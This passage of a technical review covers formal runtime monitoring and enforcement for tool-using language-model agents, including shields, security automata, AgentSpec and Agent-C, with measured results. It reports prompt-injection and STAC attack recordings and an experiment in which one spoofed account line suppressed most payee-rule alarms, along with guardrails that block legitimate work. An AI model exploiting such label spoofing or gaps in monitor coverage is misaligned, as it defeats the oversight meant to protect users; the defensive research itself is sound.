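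Language models write well-formed formulas much more often than correct ones. In *LTLGuard* (2026), Mistral-Nemo-12B, a small open model, produced well-formed LTL in 51.4 per cent of cases and the right meaning in 31.4 per cent when it had no aids. In its best configuration, which added grammar constraints and relevant examples, the figures were 92.8 and 67.1 per cent. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 8.3 per cent of the formulas from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the right meaning, or 14.7 per cent when the prompt included five examples. The studies used different test sets, so their figures are not directly comparable.

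GPT-4o's most common mistake was using invented terms or terms that did not match the supplied context. In a monitor, the effect of such a mistake depends on where the term appears in the formula. If the refund rule begins "payout → …" and the labelling function produces only "refund", the condition is never true and the rule never raises an alarm. A program can catch this error by comparing the formula's terms with the labelling function's list, but it cannot detect that the author wrote "until" where "since" was needed.

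Invented terms also complicate scoring, because two formulas with different term names are not logically equivalent even when both are faithful translations. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses language models to judge the translations and checks their judgments against an expert audit.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives a much-quoted range of 24.8 to 34.2 per cent for translation accuracy. The figures measure translation into PDDL, a language for planning problems in which the model has to state the starting situation and the goal, rather than into temporal logic. Both come from one benchmark, *Planetarium* (2024), which covers three simple domains such as stacking blocks. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without examples and the higher one is for the best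 fine-tuned model. For LTL, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models exceed 90 per cent on well-formedness, but they give no comparable figure for meaning. They found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10 per cent across open-ended tasks.

The review is weak evidence. A single reviewer chose the studies. When three of its authors later repeated the search, they found only 13 of the 38 studies, plus ten earlier ones that met the criteria but that the review had missed. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for seven of the review's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

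GPT-4o's scores are also weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 perform. In Bollig's experiment, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra used tests to find its own misplaced "since". This result supports testing any formula on short traces for which a person has already worked out the correct verdicts.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automate both the translation and some of the checking. Their target is Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services developed. The pipeline works as follows:

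1. A program derives a schema from the agent's tool definitions. It lists the actions and data fields that a rule may mention.
2. A language model reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts the rules.
3. A "hard critic", which is ordinary software, looks for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions, and rules that can never have any effect.
4. A "soft critic", made up of two language-model steps, assesses whether the rules match the meaning of the policy.
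5. The critics' objections go back to the drafting model, and the cycle repeats.

The hard critic catches invented terms. Only the soft critic checks whether a well-formed rule has the wrong meaning, and it is a language model that can itself make errors.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records. Another team had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. The generated rules covered more of the policy, though Mondl and colleagues do not say how many of the 88 were translated correctly. When they replayed recorded runs, the rules would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs of ordinary, non-adversarial tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. A rule that forbids every change would have blocked all 259, so a high block rate is not evidence that the rules translate the policy faithfully.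 Two of the most frequently triggered rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before a change. The experiment did not measure how much useful work an agent could still do. Some of the rules also came from the other team's code instead of the written policy.

Cedar also keeps no memory of earlier requests and decides each one from the data that come with it. Mondl and colleagues leave temporal logic to future work. A rule such as "check for allergies before ordering medication" works only if software outside Cedar records the earlier check and passes it in. The temporal reasoning then takes place in the labelling function, which Cedar's checks do not cover.

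Sankar and colleagues had a model draft LeanGuard's rules too, but people reviewed and corrected them. The final set has 45 rules for 43 tools in three customer-service domains. A machine-checked proof establishes that LeanGuard's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules, but not that the rules state the policy correctly.

### A monitor run on recorded attacks

An experiment by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, shows how much the labels matter in practice. They ran MonPoly, the monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, only on existing recordings of agents. Their main sources were AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the e-mails and web pages that an agent reads, and STAC, a set of attacks in which harmless-looking calls lead up to a harmful one.

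They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action. The five kinds are destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings. The rule for destructive actions is:

G ∀a (destructive(a) → P approved(a))

The labelling function matched words in tool names. "Delete" or "purge" marked a destructive action, and "confirm" or "approve" marked an approval.

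| Recordings | Number | Share with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |

Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. This makes a fault in the monitor unlikely, but all four used the same labels, so their agreement does not rule out a labelling error. One STAC chain consists of a search, a read, a call named "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. The labelling function counted the third call as an approval, so none of the monitors flagged the chain. But the agent made that call itself, and the call's name does not show that any person agreed.

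Kekatos and colleagues also found errors in their own labelling function. One of its patterns for approvals, "ack", matched unrelated tools in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and some tools that only read data counted as approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent and lowered false alarms from 31.7 to 29.3 per cent, without any change to the formulas. A different edit to the word list could have weakened the rules while also leaving the formulas unchanged. The corrected function's labels exactly matched their hand labels for 47 of a sample of 54 tool names.

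The alarm rates are weak evidence about temporal logic, because each AgentDojo run has a single user message at the start and so contains no approvals of later actions. Without approvals, the rule "no risky action without approval" reduces to "no risky action", which a list of forbidden words could enforce equally well. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to move money, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. Approvals can be recorded, however. In τ-bench, a simulated customer keeps talking to the agent, and 52.5 per cent of the recordings contain explicit permission before a change.

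The recordings also lack much of the information needed to establish provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the payee is a supplier from the transaction history, and in the other it is an account number that appears only in an attacker's e-mail. The sequence of calls is identical, so a rule can separate the runs only by tracking the payee:

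G ∀p (transfer(p) → P known_payee(p))

When this rule replaced the general payment rule, the false-alarm rate in the banking tasks fell from 44 to 24 per cent, and the detection rate fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 harmless runs, but recordings of other models showed changes in the same direction.

The rule depends on the label "known_payee", which an attacker can influence. At first, the labelling function accepted a payee from any text formatted like an account entry. Kekatos and colleagues added one such line naming the attacker's account to each of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged, and 94 per cent of the alarms disappeared. They then changed the function to accept a payee only from the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The added line no longer suppressed alarms, and the results on unaltered recordings stayed the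 same, so a test without an attacker would not have distinguished the two versions. The new version still fails if an attacker can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, whether that source is trusted, an approval number, and the state before and after the action. None of the attack collections they examined records real timestamps, so nobody can use those collections to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old", and they had to write their own logs to test such rules.

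### Behaviour that no rule covers

Even when the labels and formulas are correct, the rules cover only what someone thought to forbid. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the STAC attacks that their rules missed mainly to final actions outside the five kinds, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar. They could add rules for these actions, but only after seeing the attacks. On R-Judge, a broader collection of agent records, the same rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe cases and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved privacy leaks, false information or bad advice, which depend on the meaning of a text and leave no distinctive pattern of tool calls.

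A designer can reverse the default and allow only actions that a rule expressly permits. LeanGuard does this for tool calls, so it refuses actions that nobody foresaw, including legitimate ones. In DTap's medical tasks, for example, it blocked patient registration.

Such a default covers only the channel that the enforcer controls. LeanGuard checks the agent's tool calls but not its replies, and its rules formalise only the parts of each policy that concern tool calls. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that did harm through the text of the reply succeeded in 41.0 per cent of episodes without LeanGuard and 30.2 per cent with it.

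## How an enforcer intervenes, and which rules it can guarantee

The simplest enforcer can only stop the run. Others can drop, add or delay events, or act several steps before a violation would occur. These abilities determine which rules an enforcer can guarantee, as long as its labels are correct.

### Stopping the run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, who co-authored the definition of safety in Section 1, gave the first precise account of what such a program can enforce. He describes the enforcer as a security automaton, a state machine that reads each event just before the system carries it out. If the automaton's current state has a transition for the event, the automaton changes state and the event goes ahead. Otherwise, the enforcer terminates the system. The refund rule needs two states, "verified" and "not verified", and the second has no transition for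 a refund. On the trace "verified, logout, refund", the logout moves the automaton to "not verified", so the enforcer terminates the system before the refund.

An enforcer of this kind can guarantee only safety properties. Suppose the trace, including the proposed event, does not comply with the rule, but some continuation of it would. If the enforcer stops the run, it may cut off a run that would have complied. If it allows the event, the run may end there, in violation. Neither choice is right in every case, because the right one depends on events that have not happened yet. Only safety properties avoid this problem, because they are the rules for which no continuation of a non-compliant trace complies.

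Whether a deadline rule passes this test depends on how it treats runs that end early. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies only finite runs and considers the rule that a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. A run that ends after eight steps with the resource still held breaks this rule, but a release at the ninth step would have made it comply. Read this way, the rule is not a pure safety property, but it becomes one if it exempts runs that end before the deadline.

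Stopping a run can also cause harm. In another of their examples, a system's operators tell programmers that they may use a resource twice before releasing it, then discover that the system can handle only one use. An enforcer that stops the run at the second use also prevents the release, so the resource stays locked. An enforcer that drops only the second use lets the run continue and release the resource.

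### Dropping, adding and holding back events

Ligatti and colleagues treat an enforcer as an editor that receives the events the system attempts and passes on a possibly different sequence. They define four such machines.

| Machine | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| truncation automaton | pass events on, or stop the run | stop before a forbidden file access |
| suppression automaton | also drop single events | drop a login without authentication and wait for a proper one |
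| insertion automaton | pass events on, add events, or stop the run | add the showing of a ticket before a passenger boards a cable car |
| edit automaton | drop and add events, and so hold events back and release them later | hold back a purchase until the payment arrives |

Agent-C drops events in this sense, so a customer whose refund fails can still ask about a delivery in the same session.

Ligatti and colleagues judge an enforcer's changes to a run by two standards, soundness and transparency. An enforcer is sound if everything it passes on obeys the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an enforcer that blocks everything is sound for any rule that a run without events satisfies. Transparency rules out that solution by requiring that a run which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

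The requirement that a compliant run keep its meaning has a strict and a loose version. Under the strict version, which the paper calls precise enforcement, the enforcer must pass on each event of a compliant run unchanged before it considers the next one. The loose version, effective enforcement, requires only that the output be equivalent to the original run. The designer defines equivalence for each system. For example, closing a file twice may count as the same as closing it once.

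Under the strict version, the extra abilities add nothing if the system might attempt any sequence of events, which was the cautious assumption about language-model agents in Section 1. In that case, all four machines enforce exactly the safety properties. To enforce anything more, a machine would have to alter a non-compliant beginning that might still become compliant. If the run did become compliant, the machine would already have broken the requirement to pass on its events one by one.

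Under the loose version, an edit automaton can enforce any rule on finite runs, as long as the empty run complies and a program can decide whether any given run complies. The automaton holds back events until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. The output is the longest compliant prefix of the run, which is the whole run if the run complies.

The paper's example is a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a customer takes three apples, the automaton holds back that event. If the next event is a payment for three apples, it passes on both events. Otherwise, it issues a warning and abandons the purchase. A truncation automaton cannot do this, because it must either let the customer take the apples before paying or stop a customer who was about to pay. Databases use the same method for transactions, which take effect completely or not at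 all.

Holding back events works only if the system can continue without their results. When the refund agent looks up an order, the model needs the reply to choose its next step, so holding back the lookup would stall the agent. For interactive programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict standard, which again limits the enforcer to safety properties. The enforcer could still hold back an e-mail or a final payment order, because the model can usually continue without the result.

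The same difficulty affects the rule that every request is eventually answered. In theory, an edit automaton enforces this rule by holding back each request until the answer appears, but in practice the server cannot answer a request it has not received.

Insertion is also limited because, as Ligatti and colleagues note, an enforcer may be unable to produce some things, such as passwords and secret keys. The enforcer can add a call to the shop's identity check before a refund, but it cannot supply the customer's password.

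### Events that an enforcer can see but not prevent

The argument for safety properties assumed that the enforcer can stop any event. Schneider noted that some safety properties cannot be enforced, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues worked out which ones in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They divide events into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can detect but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable, and an administrator's decision to give someone new permissions is also only observable for most enforcers.

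The following two rules about time are both safety properties in the usual sense. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The second requires every request to lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops in the meantime.

The login rule is enforceable because only a login can break it, and the enforcer can refuse logins until enough time has passed. Enforcing it does not require preventing the failure or speeding up the clock, which the enforcer cannot do.

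The delivery rule is not enforceable in this way:

| Event | Can the enforcer prevent it? | Delivery rule |
|---|---|---|
| request | yes | kept |
| ticks 1 to 3 | no | kept, because a delivery may still come |
| tick 4 | no | broken |

The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the enforcer cannot prevent that tick by stopping the system, because the clock keeps running. It could stop the system after the third tick, but that would also end runs in which the delivery was about to arrive. It could also refuse every request, which would be sound but not transparent.

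Basin and colleagues use a stricter definition of safety than the usual one, requiring that the event that first makes a violation irreparable always be controllable. They prove that an enforcer of Schneider's type exists exactly when the rule meets this condition, the empty trace complies, and a program can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one. Earlier work had already pointed out the need for a computable check, including *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, which corrected Schneider's original account.

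The refund rule passes the test because only a refund can break it, and the enforcer controls refunds. The enforcer cannot prevent a customer from logging out, but a logout never breaks the rule.

A rule-writer can run this test before deployment. If the rule is an automaton with exactly one next state for each event, they only need to look for a state from which an unpreventable event leads to a violation. The test is harder if the rule is an LTL formula. Basin and colleagues prove that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so known methods need a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. If the formula includes time intervals, the memory needed can also grow exponentially.

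Whether a rule can be enforced depends on which events the designer classifies as preventable and which as only observable. One example rule requires a system, after a failure, to undo all its earlier steps in reverse order before it continues. This rule would be enforceable if the enforcer could prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur while the system is still undoing those steps.

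An enforcer with more abilities could guarantee some deadline rules by making the delivery itself before the fourth tick. It has to act before the rule is broken, and it needs a way to calculate how early to act.

### Shields: solving a game in advance

A shield makes this calculation before the run. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error. Both papers treat enforcement as a game between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses everything else and may do whatever the designer's model allows. The system wins if the rule holds forever.

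Each state of the game combines a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the environment model. The procedure for finding the states from which the system can win is short:

1. Start with the set W of all states in which the rule has not been broken.
2. Remove every state in which no action keeps all possible next states inside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out.

The remaining states form the winning region. From each of these states, at least one action keeps the system in the region regardless of what the environment does. The shield allows every such action and no others.

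Suppose a valve must be shut within 3 steps of opening and takes 2 steps to close. It opens at step 0. In the table below, "open" means that no close command has been given.

| State | After "close" | After "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| open, step 0 | closing since step 0 | open, step 1 |
| open, step 1 | closing since step 1 | open, step 2 |
| open, step 2 | not shut at step 3 | not shut at step 3 |
| closing since step 0 | shut at step 2 | shut at step 2 |
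| closing since step 1 | shut at step 3 | shut at step 3 |

The state "not shut at step 3" breaks the rule, so W starts with all the other states. The first round removes "open, step 2" because both of its actions lead to a violation. The second round removes nothing, because the close command is still safe in "open, step 1". The shield therefore allows both actions at step 0 and only the close command at step 1.

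A blocker that waits until an event would break the rule behaves differently:

| Step | Situation | Last-moment blocker | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the valve opens | no objection | allows "close" and "wait" |
| 1 | no command yet | no objection | allows only "close" |
| 2 | still no command | no objection, although a violation is now certain | does not let the run get here |
| 3 | the valve is not shut | reports a violation | does not let the run get here |

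At step 2 the trace is not yet a bad prefix. The formula does not specify how fast valves move, so under the formula alone the valve could still be shut at step 3. The violation is certain only once the model of the valve is taken into account. At step 3 the blocker cannot prevent the violation, because the passing of time breaks the rule and the blocker cannot block time.

The iteration can remove more states if the environment has choices. Suppose that the valve sometimes sticks and needs three steps to close instead of two. A command at step 1 may then come too late, so the first round removes both "open, step 2" and "closing since step 1". The second round removes "open, step 1", because both of its actions now lead to removed states. The shield must therefore give the close command at step 0. If the valve can take four steps, even a command at step 0 may come too late, so the shield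 never allows anyone to open the valve.

The game adds nothing for the refund rule, because the agent can always decline to pay. No state forces a violation, so the shield blocks the same refunds as a last-moment blocker would. Planning ahead matters when time or other parties can turn an allowed state into a violation. The shop in Section 2, for example, must pay approved refunds but must not pay after a fraud alert. The monitor there reported a violation when the alert arrived. If payment were due within ten steps, a shield would forbid the approval, because an alert could arrive before the payment. If approval and payment are always separate events, the shield would forbid every approval. The designer would learn before deployment that the payment rule needs an exception for fraud.

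A shield that only removes options also assumes that the agent will pick one of the remaining ones. In the game, waiting is an action, so the shield can remove it and leave only "close". But a language model may let time pass without choosing "close", by producing more text or nothing at all. To guarantee a deadline, the shield must be able to send the required command itself.

### Shields in use

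Bloem and colleagues designed their shield for circuits, which an enforcer can neither halt nor delay, so it has to correct a faulty output in the same time step. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The lights must follow three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes directly from one road to the other. The researchers planted two bugs in a controller, one of which skipped the red phase only in rare circumstances. Their tool generated a shield for the three rules in a fraction of a second. A shield depends only on the rules and on the controller's input and output signals, so the tool did not need the controller's design.

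The shield must also interfere as little as possible, since the controller serves purposes that the three rules do not cover, such as keeping traffic moving. If the controller wrongly gives both roads green while the farm road has right of way, the shield can keep the farm road's green or switch both lights to red. It cannot determine which of these the controller should have produced, so it tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. The designer also sets a limit k on how many steps in a row the shield may deviate from the controller. If a second violation occurs while the shield is still recovering from the first, it continues to enforce the rules but no longer minimizes its interference.

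Shields become harder to compute as the number of rules grows. The automaton for several rules can have as many states as the product of their individual state counts, so forty rules with two states each can produce 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. In the worst case, the method of Bloem and colleagues takes time exponential in that product. Building forty separate shields avoids combining the automata, but one shield may then forbid the only action that another allows.

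Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before a learning agent's choice, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after the choice, where it replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. The second placement therefore also works with an agent that has finished learning.

A 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry illustrates the effect of planning. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In the worst case, three seconds of inflow add 6 litres and nothing flows out, so a tank at 93 litres reaches 99, still below the limit.

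In their experiments, agents learned to move through grid worlds, drive a simulated car, play the submarine game Seaquest and control the tank. The researchers report computing times for every shield except Seaquest's, and none exceeded two seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. The shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tasks, although the shield made no difference to performance in Seaquest. These were small problems with simple rules, and for the grid worlds the shield had an exact model of the environment.

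An agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. If the shield replaces an unsafe choice and the agent still receives the normal reward, the agent can learn to make that choice. Punishing such choices helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee the agent will learn to avoid them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training. Without it, the agent could be less safe than one would expect from its record.

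### Handing over to a backup controller

Computing the full winning region is often impractical for machines whose position and speed vary continuously. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a smaller safe region instead. Their design builds on an older engineering idea, the Simplex architecture, and has three parts:

- A performance controller does the job well but may be faulty. It can be a complex program or a human driver.
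- A backup controller is simpler and can keep the rule forever, but only from certain states, which form the high assurance region.
- An assurance mechanism decides which of the two controls the machine.

The machine starts inside the high assurance region. At each time step, the assurance mechanism does the following:

1. It asks the performance controller for its next few inputs.
2. It simulates their effect and runs a three-verdict monitor, of the kind described in Section 2, on the predicted trace.
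3. If the plan leads into the high assurance region without breaking the rule, the mechanism applies the first input and stores the rest as a recovery plan.
4. If not, it carries out the recovery plan stored one step earlier and then hands over to the backup controller.

The machine may leave the high assurance region only while a checked way back is stored in memory. If the environment can disturb the machine, the mechanism calculates all the states the machine might reach, and the whole set must end up inside the region.

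Abate and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car that a person drove by remote control. The car had to be moving faster than 2 metres per second when it passed a mark 2.54 metres from the start. The backup controller could only brake, so the high assurance region contained the positions and speeds from which the car could stop before the mark, and all states after a successful pass. The driver first accelerated in a way that would satisfy the rule, and the mechanism let the car leave the region. When the driver then gave inputs that might have made the car pass too slowly, the mechanism switched to the stored plan, and the car passed fast enough. Braking was no longer guaranteed to be safe at the time of the switch, so a system that always responds to danger by stopping might have broken the rule. The paper describes this one trial, which shows that the design can run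 on a real vehicle but not how reliable it is.

Abate and colleagues write the rule as ¬Tower U (Tower ∧ Fast), where "Tower" means that the car has passed the mark. Like ¬refund U verified in Section 1, this formula has a liveness part, which requires the car to pass the mark eventually. A car that brakes to a halt before the mark never fulfils that part. The backup controller guarantees only the safety part.

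The architecture could also suit an agent that makes bank transfers. For many tasks, stopping and calling a person is a sufficient backup. But if the agent stops after taking money from one account and before paying it into another, the customer is left without the money. The enforcer could allow the withdrawal only when it has stored and checked the steps that complete or reverse the transfer. This requires a program that can predict the effect of each step, which is realistic for a bank's own software but much less so for a website the agent has never used.

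### What the guarantee assumes about the environment

Shields and backup controllers both depend on a model of the environment. A shield's model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the environment can really do, or the shield will miss dangers. If the model also includes too much behavior that can't happen, the shield forbids harmless actions, as with the valve that nobody may open. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method but consider it unavoidable, because whether an action is safe depends on what can happen next.

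Their construction requires the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so it counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system. Once such behaviour occurs, the shield allows every action from then on. This would happen, for example, if a valve took five steps to close when the model allowed at most three. A designer who wants the system to fail closed must add a separate response for such cases, such as switching to a backup controller.

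The game also leaves out how likely each event is. Even if the valve sticks only once in a million closings, the shield must treat every closing as one that may stick. Newer methods use probabilities, but most assume that the designer knows them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) requires only a set of possible values for each probability. The rule is an LTL formula with a minimum probability, and the agent must satisfy the formula with at least that probability even under the worst values in the sets. The paper proves that the shield permits all the ways of acting that are safe in this sense and no others.

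Suppose the valve sticks for one extra step in 1 to 3 per cent of closings. If the operator waits until step 1 to give the command, the valve shuts in time with a probability of at least 97 per cent. For a single opening, a shield with a required minimum probability of 95 per cent would permit this wait, while one with a minimum of 99 per cent would require the command at step 0. But the minimum applies to the whole run. Over 20 openings with a 3 per cent risk each, the chance of no violation is only about 54 per cent if the closings are independent.

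Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine the shield with existing methods that estimate the sets from observed behaviour. This adds a second uncertainty to the guarantee, because the true probabilities lie inside the estimated sets only with a certain confidence. The guarantee also requires the environment to keep behaving as it did when the data were collected. That assumption is reasonable for many valves but doubtful for an agent that deals with the public, because an attacker who finds out what the shield permits can change tactics, and estimates from earlier sessions then no longer apply.

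## Enforcement on language-model agents: systems and measured results

A language model's next step is hard to predict, but it acts on the outside world only through tool calls. These calls pass through ordinary software, which can check them at several points.

The earliest point is during token generation. A model writes a call in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a program can inspect the text as the model writes it. If an argument has the wrong form, the program can discard just that argument and let the model continue from there. This requires the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which commercial providers do not release.

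A program can also check the model's complete tool call before the tool runs. This works with any model, but if the program refuses the call, the model has to rewrite all of it.

A check after the run can settle rules that were undecided during the run, such as "the agent closes every file it opens", but it cannot prevent violations. Researchers can also use the results to compare or train models.

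### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, check each step before the agent carries it out. A rule in their system, AgentSpec, names an event, the conditions under which the rule applies, and a response. One example concerns an agent that can move money:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
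- Enforce: ask the user to inspect the transfer.

An action, a change in the environment, or the end of the task can trigger a rule. The conditions are Python functions that return true or false. The response can be to stop the run, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or have the language model that set off the rule reconsider and correct its own plan.

AgentSpec's rule language has no temporal operators. A condition can read the run so far, so a programmer could implement the refund rule by hand, with code that sets a flag at verification and clears it at logout. But AgentSpec has no formula to check that code against.

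Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. In the first, a simulated household robot received hazardous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it over a laptop. The robot completed between 0 and 79 per cent of these instructions without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The rules also lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

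The second setting was a coding agent that received 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 per cent. The paper's headline figure is over 90 per cent, and the share reaches 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's programs lacked the requested flaw. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers let 58 run because they were harmless. The test included no ordinary coding requests, so it does not measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

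In the third setting, an autonomous driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law. Wang and colleagues adapted the rules for this setting from an earlier project on the same scenarios.

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, also generated rules. These caught 87 per cent of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, 96 per cent of the actions the rules stopped were unsafe, but they stopped only 71 per cent of all unsafe actions. One generated rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

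Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while a whole run took 10 to 25 seconds. The checking time excludes any wait for a user to answer or a model to reconsider. Wang and colleagues do not name the language model their test agents used, so it is unclear how far the results apply to current models.

### Agent-C: a solver checks every call

Agent-C, whose refund and order rules appeared in Section 1, does have temporal rules. Its language offers a few patterns, such as Before, After and Seq (one call followed by another). Before(refund, verify) requires an earlier verification for every refund. Agent-C translates the pattern into first-order logic, which has "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃), by numbering the positions in the trace:

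∀t (call(t) = refund → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ call(t′) = verify))

A pattern can also include conditions on a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and the current contents of the tool's database. Before on its own does not account for a logout in between, like the weakened formula in Section 1, but a rule-writer can add a database check that the session is still open.

When the model proposes a call, the procedure is as follows:

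1. Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types and looks up the database values that the rules mention.
2. It writes down each event so far, and the proposed call, as a fact about its position in the trace.
3. It gives these facts and the rules to Z3, an SMT solver. This is a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true.
4. If the solver finds a way to complete the trace that satisfies all the rules, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.
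5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless error call, which puts the possible reasons into the model's prompt.

Suppose the agent has looked up an order at position 0 and now proposes a refund at position 1. The rule requires a verification before position 1, but the only earlier position contains the lookup. No later step can change this, so the solver finds no solution and Agent-C blocks the refund. This is the bad-prefix test from Section 1, applied to runs that end.

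The solver searches for one ending that satisfies all the rules together, so it can detect conflicts that separate monitors would miss. The search can take a long time, and Kamath and colleagues limit it to two minutes. Agent-C runs a call only if the solver has found a solution, so it fails closed if the search times out.

Duties are harder to enforce. Under After(open, close), the solver lets the agent open a file because a close could still follow. If the model then tries to end the session with the file open, Agent-C ends the run and marks it as an error, but it does not close the file. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without this error mark satisfies the rules. The solver also treats any future tool call as possible, even one that would fail. Agent-C is therefore a last-moment blocker, not a shield in the sense of Section 4.

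Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text of a call when it uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but it has to ask a commercial model for a new call each time. Kamath and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In the online shop, going back produced an average of 18 rejected tokens each time the agent called the model, compared with 257 for asking again. Both methods enforced the same rules, but task success was 42.1 per cent when Agent-C went back and 36.5 per cent when it asked again.

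### Agent-C's results on retail and airline tasks

The main test used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues encoded the written policies as Agent-C rules and ran each task three times. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the rules throughout.

| Agent and tasks | Runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
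|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every run followed the rules. All of these models date from 2025 and have since been superseded.

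The gains depend partly on how the test counts success. An agent without Agent-C gets no credit for a task it completed by breaking a rule. If Agent-C blocks the violation and the agent then finds a permitted way to finish, the score rises even though the customer gets the same result. The higher scores therefore reflect more tasks completed within the rules, which doesn't necessarily mean more tasks completed overall.

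Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 per cent of retail runs and 11.8 per cent of airline runs. GPT-5's rates were 3.9 and 2.0 per cent. With Agent-C, all four rates were zero.

Other guardrails did worse in most of the tests on open-weight models. In the retail tasks, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 84.1 per cent of runs with AgentSpec and 77.1 per cent with DynaGuard, the guardrail from Section 1 in which a second model judges each step. DynaGuard also blocked so much legitimate work that success fell from 25.5 per cent without a guardrail to 9.6 per cent. It did not reduce harm in the adversarial retail tasks, where the agent carried out 19.6 per cent of the harmful requests with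 DynaGuard and 13.7 per cent without it, although with only 17 tasks this difference may be due to chance.

The comparison with AgentSpec is less clear. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and a condition in AgentSpec can be any Python function, so some of the violations may come from how they encoded the policy rather than from a limit of AgentSpec. In the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded slightly more often with AgentSpec (38.7 per cent) than with Agent-C (35.8 per cent).

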